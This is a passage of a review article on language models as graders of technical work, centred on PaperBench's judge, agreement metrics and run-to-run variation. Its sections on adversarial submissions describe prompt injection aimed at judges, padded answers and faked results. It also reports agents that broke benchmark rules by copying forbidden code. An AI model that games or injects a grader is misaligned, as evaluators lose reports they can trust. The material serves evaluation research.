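# Language models as judges of complex technical work: agreement with experts, run-to-run variation and adversarial submissions

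## What a model judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A model judge is a language model that grades work, together with its prompt and any tools it can use. Developers use such judges mainly to score the output of other models, and researchers have also tried them on exam scripts written by people. The work being graded, here called the submission, can be as short as a chat reply. The harder cases would take a human expert hours to mark, such as an attempt to replicate a research paper, a financial model in a spreadsheet, a mathematical proof or a legal analysis. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, introduced a judge for work of this kind. The paper acknowledges that the judge was less accurate than an expert, was not deterministic and still needed stress-testing with adversarial submissions.

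### Why tests and experts are not enough

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run a function and compare its output with an expected value. An answer key does the same for an exam with fixed answers. Both methods require someone to know in advance what a correct result looks like and where it will appear, which is rarely possible for complex work. Two sound replications of the same paper may share no code, keep their results in different files and produce slightly different numbers. One PaperBench criterion requires the recorded scores to show that removing a component of a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup. A reader can find the scores and check this, but someone writing a script beforehand would have to guess their location and format, and the script might accept numbers that the agent had typed in rather than computed.

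Experts can do this reading, but slowly. Starace and colleagues found that marking a single replication attempt could take tens of hours. For a cost comparison, they assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt, against about $66 for their model judge. Marking all 646 runs in their experiments by hand would have cost roughly $775,000 at $1,200 each. Even isolated yes-or-no checks are slow to mark by hand. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), human labels for 2,458 of them took about 500 person-hours, or about 12 minutes each.

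### Forms of judging

The simplest judge reads a submission and returns one overall score, for example from 1 to 10. This takes little computation, but the score alone does not show what earned or lost marks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. They also described pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A comparison can detect differences too small to change an overall score. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of submissions (20 submissions make 190 pairs), and many judges favour an answer because of the position in which it appears. A more basic drawback for technical work, which *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out, is that pairwise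 judging does not rate an answer on its own, so someone who learns that one spreadsheet beats another still does not know whether either is fit for use.

Evaluations of long technical work therefore tend to use a rubric, a written list or tree of criteria, and the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. In a tree only the leaves receive verdicts. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it,

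$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a leaf that passes and 0 for one that fails, and $w_i$ is its weight. The same calculation then runs upwards to the root. PaperBench's 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves between them, each small enough that an expert who knows the paper should be able to check it in under 15 minutes. A rubric does not remove judgement from grading. It hands part of it to whoever chose the criteria and weights, and Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would be no less valid.

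Judging each criterion in a separate request costs more money, because the model may have to reread the whole submission for each verdict. Combining criteria in one request saves money but can reduce accuracy. When Peng and colleagues tested this on long records of coding agents at work, every model became less accurate once a request contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

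Any of these judges can also receive a reference answer, a correct solution for comparison. In an early test by Zheng and colleagues on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out independently beforehand. In at least one case, the model could solve the problem when asked separately, but the incorrect answer it was judging misled it. The judge in *RealMath-Eval* (2026) scores a student's solution using both a rubric and a reference answer. A reference helps less where many different answers would be acceptable, as in a legal memorandum.

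Finally, judges differ in what they can do before they decide. An agentic judge can open files, run code or search the submission. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* has a Python interpreter, so it can recompute a figure instead of relying on whether it looks plausible. PaperBench's judge was not agentic. When a submission was too long to read in full, the judge ranked the files by relevance and read only the top ones, so evidence in the other files could not affect the verdict.

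### Measuring agreement with an expert

A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a verdict that a criterion is met when it is not. In a condensed example from Peng and colleagues, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant refused, but its refusal revealed a hidden instruction, which the criterion forbade. The judge saw the refusal and passed the criterion. A false fail is the reverse, and Peng and colleagues trace many of these to judges that add their own requirements, such as a particular wording.

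Let $TP$ be the number of criteria that judge and expert both pass, $FP$ the number of false passes and $FN$ the number of false fails. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that the expert also passes. Recall is the share of the expert's passes that the judge also passes. F1 combines them, and is high only when both are:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

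These formulas cover only passes. An analyst can also compute F1 for fails and average the two scores to get a macro F1. "Macro" means only that every group counts equally, and the groups differ from study to study. PaperBench, for example, averages over papers. Peng and colleagues use a related measure, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true passes and the share of true fails that the judge gets right.

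Cohen's kappa starts from a different worry, namely that two graders who both pass nearly everything will agree often without reading anything. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise if each grader handed out the same number of passes and fails at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

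Suppose an expert and a judge each grade 100 criteria, each passes 90, and they agree on 90. They must then both pass 85 and both fail 5, with 5 false passes and 5 false fails. Chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$. Despite the 90% agreement, the judge caught only five of the ten criteria that the expert failed. A second judge that passed all 100 criteria without reading the work would also agree with the expert on 90, but its kappa would be 0.

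| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert | 90% | 90% |
| F1 for passes | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 over passes and fails | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0 |

On the first two measures, the worthless judge scores as well or slightly better. The University of York's *Cohen’s Kappa*, teaching notes on measurement in health research, describes the reverse case, in which an observer who always answers "No" still reaches 80% agreement with a colleague.

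Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common passes are as well as on how good the graders are. By the York formula, two independent graders who are each right 95% of the time reach a kappa of 0.81 if half of all criteria deserve a pass, 0.61 if 90% do, and 0.25 if 98% do. When the split is very uneven, kappa can even turn negative. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, raters gave identical scores on one dimension 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11. By contrast, two groups of human graders in the study by Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of criteria, barely more than in the worked example, and their kappa was 0.808, which implies a nearly even split of passes and fails. McHugh, in a 2012 article on reliability in medical research, recommends reporting both percentage agreement and kappa. It also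 helps to know a judge's pass rate, since neither figure is easy to interpret without it.

Marks on a scale need a measure that treats a near miss as better than a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa does this by giving each disagreement a penalty that grows with the square of its size. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), which uses it as the main measure, the penalty when one grader chooses level $a$ and the other level $b$ on a scale of $L$ levels is

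$$d_{ab} = \left(\frac{a-b}{L-1}\right)^2.$$

Let $D_o$ be the average penalty over the marks that the two graders actually gave, and $D_e$ the average penalty that chance would produce if each grader kept the same mix of marks. Then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$ On a five-level scale a disagreement of one level carries a penalty of 1/16, and a disagreement of four levels carries the full penalty of 1. The choice of weights matters a good deal. The York notes work through 366 patients whose health a family doctor and a health visitor each rated on four levels. Plain kappa was 0.13, kappa with penalties proportional to the distance was 0.23, and with squared penalties it was 0.35. A quadratic weighted kappa from one study should therefore not be set beside a plain kappa from another.

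Some studies instead report correlation, which measures only how closely the judge's marks rise and fall with the expert's. A judge that gives every script 20 marks more than the expert does has a perfect correlation with the expert but never gives the same mark. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) prioritizes quadratic weighted kappa for this reason.

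### Experts as the yardstick

All of these measures treat the expert's verdict as correct, although experts disagree with one another. If two experts agree on 80% of criteria, a judge that agrees with each of them on 80% is about as interchangeable with them as they are with each other, and a target of 95% would make no sense. A judge's agreement with experts should therefore be compared with the experts' agreement with each other, on the same submissions and by the same measure. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) first measures consistency among three human graders, which it treats as a "reliability ceiling", and then compares each model with their consensus. "Ceiling" is a little too strong, because a consensus of three graders is less variable than any one grader's marks, and a model may match it better than the graders match each other.

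In tests by Peng and colleagues, the best judge of research reports reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% and the best judge of coding work reached 89.4%, so they erred on roughly one verdict in twenty and one in ten. Human graders, scored against the same final labels, reached 94.5% and 90.5%, which makes the judges about as accurate as the graders. If anything, the comparison favours the humans, because the final labels came from the human verdicts and were rechecked only where two groups disagreed. On the other hand, the graders were trained annotators, not specialists, and the team had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, while real rubrics keep such criteria.

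The comparison with human agreement goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human graders on 85% of comparisons on this set, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%.

That result helped model judges gain acceptance, but it did not establish how well they judge long technical work. The graders, mostly graduate students, were voting on which of two short answers they preferred, so there was often no factually correct choice. Many of the pairs were also easy to judge. Agreement rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. When ties counted, the agreement figures for the first question in each two-question set dropped to 66% and 63%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, later ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and equated 85%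 agreement with a kappa of about 0.48, although part of that gap probably arises because their percentage omits ties and their kappa appears to include them. The coding records that Peng and colleagues used are much longer, averaging 49,400 tokens (word fragments), and judging one criterion may require evidence from throughout a record.

### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

A judge's accuracy is how closely its verdicts match those of experts. Its consistency is how closely its verdicts match one another when it grades the same submission again. The opposite of consistency is run-to-run variation, which has several causes, including random sampling of the model's output. Consistency is much cheaper to measure because it needs no experts, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 short answers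 three times each. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, repeated its exact score on 97.3% of answers, but its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and were on average 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The human graders' ratings correlated with one another at 0.967, so disagreement among them does not explain the low correlation. Both judges were old and weak by 2026 standards, but Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a widely used commercial model. Its test-retest reliability was above 0.95, but it was repeating a bias, since its choices departed by 12.5 percentage points from an even split between the two answer positions.

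Robustness is a judge's accuracy on submissions made to mislead it. An accuracy figure applies only to the kind of submissions it was measured on, so a high score on ordinary work does not show that a judge is robust. Misleading submissions can come from a student, a company selling a model, or a model that has learned in training which answers earn reward.

Adversarial submissions may contain planted errors or false claims of completed work. To test a judge with planted errors, a researcher inserts a known fault into sound work, such as a reversed inequality in a proof, and records whether the judge finds it. Because the researcher knows the right verdict in advance, this measures false passes directly and needs no second expert. A submission with false claims may describe an experiment that never ran or contain results typed in by hand. PaperBench guards against typed-in results by rerunning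 the submitted code on a clean machine before grading, so that new output can be distinguished from numbers that were already there.

Polished but empty text exploits judges' bias towards length and fluency. Zheng and colleagues tested a simple version by taking 23 answers that contained numbered lists and adding a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7% of the time. Other adversarial text ignores the task and tells the judge, openly or in hidden characters, to award a high mark. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the submission as one stream of text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports adding rules against such prompt injection to its judges' prompts. The rules were modelled on patterns that had appeared in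 preliminary experiments, so they may not cover new ones.

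## PaperBench: grading attempts to replicate machine-learning papers

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from 20 papers in the Spotlight and Oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). An agent receives a paper and a list of clarifications from the paper's authors. It must submit a code repository containing a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs the experiments from start to finish. The agent can browse the web but may not use the authors' code, and it never sees the rubric.

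### The rubric tree

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then checked and corrected it. This process took several weeks per paper. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who agreed to help. The rubrics range in size from 69 leaves for a paper on generative models to 1,963 for one on neural networks that solve differential equations.

Each leaf is one of three types. A Code Development leaf passes if the source code correctly implements some part of the paper. An Execution leaf passes if a particular step succeeded when `reproduce.sh` ran. A Result Match leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper. The 20 rubrics contain 3,674 Code Development leaves, 4,076 Execution leaves and 566 Result Match leaves.

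In principle the Result Match leaves would be enough, because replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other types so that an agent gets some credit for writing sound code even if it fails to run it. In 2025 agents earned almost nothing beyond this partial credit. The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall, with 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match.

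A small invented rubric shows how the tree turns verdicts into a score. It has two branches, "method" with weight 2 and "comparison with a baseline" with weight 3.

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight in branch | Verdict | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Encoder implemented | Code Development | 1 | Pass | 10% |
| Method | Loss function implemented | Code Development | 1 | Pass | 10% |
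| Method | Training schedule follows the paper | Code Development | 2 | Fail | 20% |
| Comparison | Evaluation code written | Code Development | 1 | Pass | 12% |
| Comparison | Evaluation ran | Execution | 1 | Pass | 12% |
| Comparison | New method beats the baseline | Result Match | 3 | Fail | 36% |

The method branch scores $(1+1+0)/4 = 0.5$ and the comparison branch $(1+1+0)/5 = 0.4$. The score at the root, which PaperBench calls the Replication Score, is

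$$S = \frac{2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0.4}{2 + 3} = 0.44.$$

The last column of the table is each leaf's share of its branch multiplied by the branch's share of the whole. For the final leaf this is $\frac{3}{5} \times \frac{3}{5} = 36\%$, so a false pass there would raise the score from 44% to 80%, while a false pass on the training schedule would raise it to 64%. Knowing a judge's accuracy per leaf is therefore not enough to tell how far a particular score is from the right one.

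### How SimpleJudge reaches a verdict

The PaperBench judge, SimpleJudge, grades every leaf in a separate request. Its default model is o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, set to high reasoning effort.

SimpleJudge begins by selecting files. For Code Development and Execution leaves, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders that hold only installed packages. For Result Match leaves, it keeps documentation and text files that are likely to contain tables of results, such as CSV and JSON files. If the remaining files fit into the model's context window with 10,000 tokens to spare, the model receives all of them. Otherwise, the model first receives the paper, the criterion and a list of file names, and ranks the files by relevance. SimpleJudge then loads the files in that order until it has loaded ten or the window is full. Because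 the model ranks the files without their contents, it may rank a file with an uninformative name, such as `utils2.py`, too low to be loaded, even if the file contains a crucial function.

What the model sees next depends on the type of leaf. Documentation, including the agent's own README, goes into every request.

| Leaf type | What the judge decides | Source code | `reproduce.sh` | Log of the run | Files the run produced |
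|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Whether the code implements the requirement correctly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Execution | Whether running the script carried out the step | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result Match | Whether the outcome agrees with the stated result | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The request also contains the paper, the authors' clarifications (some of which only the judge sees) and, for context, the preceding criteria in the rubric. The model has to describe what a correct solution would look like, compare the files with that description, and then give a 1 or a 0 with its reasons. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then converts this text into a score, a short explanation and a flag that records whether the answer contained a valid score.

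The prompt instructs the model to be strict, to stay within the criterion and to give a score even when it is unsure. It also states that all files from the submission are present and that anything missing counts as a failure. The claim that all files are present can be false for a long submission, because SimpleJudge may have left some out, and the model is then likely to fail work that the agent did.

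Starace and colleagues estimate that these separate requests use about 50 million input tokens per paper. An average rubric has 416 leaves, so each verdict uses roughly 120,000 input tokens.

### What the rerun prevents

To guard against typed-in results, PaperBench reruns each submission's script on a clean machine, for up to 12 hours in the 2025 experiments. SimpleJudge reads a results file only if its timestamp is later than the start of that run. This excludes any table the agent saved beforehand, unless the script writes it again. A submission without the script scores zero on all Execution and Result Match leaves.

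The rerun shows that a result is new, but not that the code computed it. A program that only writes the paper's figures to a file would also produce a new file with a new timestamp. A judge grading the Result Match leaf sees `reproduce.sh` but not the source code that the script calls, so it might not notice anything suspicious. The judge could still catch the trick when grading the Code Development leaves for the same experiment and fail those. But a pass on the Result Match leaf would stand, because the rubric does not specify which leaves depend on which others. Starace and colleagues mention such dependencies as a possible improvement. The design allows this cheat, but they did not observe it.

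*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, closes part of this gap. It sets agents 93 replication tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Before grading, the evaluators delete all generated output and rerun the submission with no network connection. To earn credit for a reported quantity, the submission must regenerate both the raw output and the analysis that derives the quantity from it. The judge can use the agent's report to locate evidence, but not as a substitute for it. The failures that Wu and colleagues describe include cached results that prevent a genuine rerun, which is a practical reason for deleting the output first.

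### JudgeEval: comparing the judge with human grades

To evaluate SimpleJudge, Starace and colleagues built a second dataset, JudgeEval. It covers five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. The team prepared partial replications of these papers, from scratch or by modifying the original authors' code. They then graded every leaf by hand and treated these grades as correct. The table gives macro F1, averaged over papers.

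| Judge model | F1, all leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

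PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because it scored within 0.01 of o1 at less than a twelfth of the cost. Its accuracy, precision and recall were also all 0.83. About one verdict in six was wrong, and the equal precision and recall suggest that false passes and false fails were about equally common. o1-mini was stricter, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.76.

Some of the figures for single types rest on few verdicts. One of the JudgeEval submissions replicates a reinforcement-learning paper called RICE, whose rubric has 361 leaves but only 13 of the Result Match type. Changing one verdict on those 13 leaves shifts the judge's Result Match accuracy for that submission by almost eight percentage points, and the paper has the same weight in the average as the others. o3-mini's lead over o1 on Result Match and o1's lead over o3-mini on Code Development are both uncertain. Starace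 and colleagues say that o1's lead may be noise.

Starace and colleagues also tried to make grading cheaper by cutting the tree off at a certain depth. They merged everything below the cut into one large criterion, which the judge scored between 0 and 1. On the RICE submission, a cut at the third level reduced the cost tenfold and changed the total score only slightly. The shortened version performed badly in other cases, and they present it as experimental.

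### Why reading code is harder than checking results

Every model in the table did better on Result Match than on Code Development. Even GPT-4o-mini, which was hardly better than chance on the other types, reached 0.78 on Result Match. To grade a result, the judge usually has to find some numbers and compare them with a stated pattern. If the numbers are absent, the judge can fail the leaf without further analysis.

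To grade code, the judge has to work out what a program would do without running it. One Code Development leaf, from the rubric for a reinforcement-learning paper, requires an encoder that sorts rewards into 32 bins by rescaling each reward to a value from 0 to 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. The judge must find where the program passes rewards to the encoder, which may be several files away from the encoder's definition. It must then check which minimum and maximum the program uses for rescaling, since a wrong range would put most rewards into a few bins without causing an error. The requirement also has a flaw, because a reward at the top of the range gives 32 and the bins are numbered from 0 to 31. A careful programmer would cap the value at 31, and a judge that applies the requirement literally could fail the code for departing from it.

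Starace and colleagues accept that nobody can fully establish whether code is correct without running it, which is why the full benchmark also has Execution and Result Match leaves. They released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which omits the rerun, grades only the Code Development leaves and costs about $10 per paper to judge. The relevant accuracy figure for this variant is 0.72, not 0.83. Code-Dev scores predict full scores only weakly, with a correlation of 0.48 for o1.

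A judge that only reads code can miss even glaring faults. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a judge that gave a trained model 96.67% on one run and 93.95% on the next, although most of the answers in the second run were no longer valid code. The judge favored correct syntax but did not require it. An ordinary syntax checker would have rejected the invalid answers with very little computation. The judge and task were different from PaperBench's, and in the full PaperBench the Execution leaves would expose a program that cannot start, but Code-Dev lacks that protection.

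### Is the judge a "reasonable stand-in"?

Starace and colleagues conclude from the F1 of 0.83 that SimpleJudge is a "reasonable stand-in for a human judge". They are more guarded when discussing limitations, where they say it is "not as accurate as an expert human judging submissions". JudgeEval could not have shown SimpleJudge to be more accurate than the human graders, because it treats their grades as correct. The paper's plot of accuracy against cost also gives the human expert a perfect score.

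Starace and colleagues do not report how often experts agreed with each other, so it is unknown how well a second expert would have done. Two experts would be unlikely to agree on everything, given cases like the 32 bins.

*Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark in which models write research plans, gives some idea of how closely human graders agree. Two annotators independently answered every yes-or-no rubric question for 30 plans, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 88.4% of questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.768. SimpleJudge's accuracy of 0.83 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.66 if half the leaves in JudgeEval deserved a pass. That would be somewhat below human agreement on research plans, but experts may agree less about a repository of code than about a few pages of prose. The best model judge in *Idea2Plan*, GPT-5, reached an F1 of 0.937 against the settled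 answers. All the judges tested there gave more false passes than false fails, a pattern o3-mini did not show in JudgeEval.

The choice of submissions is a more serious problem than the missing comparison between experts. The JudgeEval replications came from the research team or from the original papers' repositories. Code by a paper's authors tends to be organised around the paper's ideas and to use its terms. An agent's code can look equally complete even when a central function returns a placeholder or the experiment runs on a small fraction of the data. The agents' scripts in the 2025 experiments ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the papers' experiments would normally take far longer. JudgeEval does not show how often SimpleJudge detects such shortcuts.

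A Replication Score is the total weight of all passes, true and false, so the false passes cannot weigh more than the score. As agents, o3-mini averaged 2.6% and GPT-4o 4.1%, so SimpleJudge cannot have given much false credit to their often fragmentary work. This argument is weaker for stronger submissions, because a score of 40% leaves room for many false passes.

The description "reasonable stand-in" was fair when SimpleJudge was used to compare agents in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%, and judging errors could have reversed that order only if the judge had treated the two agents' work very differently. The evidence does not support using SimpleJudge to certify that an agent has replicated a particular finding, because about a sixth of its verdicts on single leaves were wrong even on the team's own replications.

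PaperBench also does not measure run-to-run variation in any detail. Each agent attempted each paper three times, and the scores differed widely between attempts. On a paper about image masks, for example, o1 scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8%. But each attempt produced a new submission, so the spread combines differences in the agent's work with differences in the grading, and the figures don't separate the two.

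### Later judges and adversarial submissions

JudgeEval tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and later users have mostly replaced them. *Paper2Code* (2025) describes a system that writes code from papers, and tests the system partly on PaperBench Code-Dev. The paper still used o3-mini as its default judge. For its own benchmark, it averaged the scores from several judge outputs, for example eight. Averaging reduces random variation in the grading but does not remove any consistent bias.

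In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the full benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their multi-agent system scored 33.7%, against 29.5% for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5. Grading all 20 papers once cost about $832, which they note limits how often they can repeat an evaluation. Their system's lead is therefore hard to assess. Scores on individual papers differed by far more, with each system ahead on some, and it is unclear how much the totals would change if GPT-5.4 graded the same submissions again.

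The highest scores come from the August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8, by Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3.8-Max scored highest, at 93.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.8%. The results table labels the row "PaperBench", but according to a note below it, these are Code-Dev scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. They are therefore not comparable with the 33.7% on the full benchmark. They are also not strictly comparable with o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, because both the agent and the judge have changed. The Qwen team used the same judge for every model in its table, as recommended in the documentation for the version of PaperBench in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI evaluations.

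At a score of 93%, the earlier argument about false passes is reversed. Claude Opus 4.6, as judge, can have wrongly failed this model on at most 7% of the weight, but any part of the 93% could be false passes. It was also grading the type of leaf on which the 2025 judges were weakest, with no rerun to correct it. Agents have certainly improved a great deal since 2025, and newer judges are probably more accurate too. But the difference between 93.0% and 90.5% is too small to rank two agents when nobody knows the judge's error rate.

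I found no figure for agreement with experts for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 as judges of PaperBench submissions, and no rerun of JudgeEval with newer models. Wu and colleagues, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the tasks in their own benchmark, usefully tested their system before admitting each task. They had it score successful, partly successful and invalid workflows to confirm that it withheld credit from a plausible but scientifically invalid result. If it did not, they revised the rubric or the evaluator and repeated the checks.

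There also seems to be no test of SimpleJudge with adversarial submissions. Starace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "we cannot yet rule out loopholes in our evaluation", and suggested studying whether agents can deliberately obtain scores that are too high or too low. In 10 of the 646 runs in their own experiments, an agent broke the rules by using a forbidden source such as the authors' repository. SimpleJudge could not have detected this, because it has no record of how an agent obtained its code, and copied code that works deserves a pass on every Code Development leaf. A separate program found these runs by searching the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and the team checked its findings by hand before setting the scores to zero.

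## From verdicts to a score: random variation, systematic error and correction

A judge can grade a criterion wrongly by chance, in which case a second grading would probably be right, or it can misread the criterion or the work the same way every time. Repeated grading helps only with chance errors. Correcting a systematic error requires estimating it from expert verdicts, and an estimate from one set of submissions may not hold for another.

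### Why the same judge gives different verdicts

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and, in ordinary use, draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely one, but not every provider allows that setting. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, as a judge and had to run it at a temperature of 1. In a spot check on criteria with several levels, two Luna runs gave the same verdict in 71 of 82 cases.

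Most current judges also reason at length before they decide, so a small difference between runs can grow. One run may start with the data a training script loads and find a fault there, while another starts with the loss function and never checks the data. Runs of an agentic judge can diverge in more ways, because the judge chooses which files to open and which code to run, so two runs may grade the same work on different evidence.

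The judge may also change, because a provider can update the model behind a name and a routing service can send the same request to a different host. Rao and Callison-Burch ran two parts of their experiment eight days apart using undated model names, and they acknowledge that an update or a change in routing could explain some of the differences.

A fixed model can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$. The computer returns 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside $10^{20}$, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a rounding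 difference can change which one the model picks.

Thinking Machines Lab traced this variation to changes in the server's workload. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up the sums. When the server repeats exactly the same workload, the computation that produces a model's answer gives identical results. This means the variation is mostly not caused by a graphics processor's many cores finishing, and so adding numbers, in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so to them the output changes for no apparent reason.

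To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the texts give Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out the model's arithmetic, with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

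The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The team had not put much effort into optimisation, so further work could bring the time below 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source system for serving language models, adopted the approach.

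Anyone who runs an open-weight judge can therefore get the same output each time from the same machine and software, but the output may still differ between machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors affect the output, and that in reasoning models a rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the chain of thought and even the accuracy. Determinism also does not make a verdict more likely to be right. If a judge would pass a criterion on 60% of ordinary runs, a deterministic server returns one of the two verdicts every time, and a trivial change to the prompt might produce the other.

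### How verdict noise reaches the score

Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge passes criterion $i$ and 0 if it fails it, let $p_i$ be the probability of a pass on any one run, and let the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The score is $S = \sum_i w_i v_i$. A single verdict has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is zero when the judge always decides the same way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when a pass and a fail are equally likely. If the verdicts are independent of one another,

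$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_i w_i^2 \, p_i (1-p_i).$$

Suppose a rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria. The judge passes each of 15 criteria with probability 0.8 and gives the same verdict every time on the other 85. The variance of the score is $15 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.00024$, so the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points. Two gradings of the same submission would typically differ by about two points.

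Two gradings are enough to estimate the variance of the score, even though the individual $p_i$ are unknown. Two runs give different verdicts on criterion $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so if they differ on a share $D$ of $n$ equally weighted criteria, the variance is about $D/(2n)$. In the example, two runs would differ on an average of 4.8 criteria out of 100, which again gives a variance of $0.048/200 = 0.00024$.

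Uneven weights make the score vary more from run to run. In the small invented rubric used above to explain PaperBench's scoring, one Result Match leaf carried 36% of the total. If a judge passed it with probability 0.8, that leaf alone would give the score a standard deviation of more than 14 points.

Correlated verdicts also add noise. The full formula has an extra term for every pair of criteria,

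$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_i w_i^2 \, p_i(1-p_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \,\mathrm{Cov}(v_i, v_j),$$

and the covariance is positive when two verdicts tend to change together. This is likely when one request covers several criteria, or when an agentic judge mistakes an old results file for the final one and grades a dozen criteria from it. With a correlation of 0.3 among the 15 unstable verdicts, the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 3.5 points. If all 15 always changed together it would be 6 points.

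Averaging over submissions reduces random noise further. A standard deviation of 1.5 points per paper falls to about 0.35 for the mean of 20 papers, and the difference between two such means has a standard deviation of about 0.5. On PaperBench, a multi-agent system led Codex by 4.2 points. Even if the noise per paper were three times as large, that lead would be nearly three standard deviations, so random grading noise is unlikely to explain it. The lead could still come from luck in the agents' own attempts, or from a judge that grades one system's coding style more leniently.

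### When every criterion must pass

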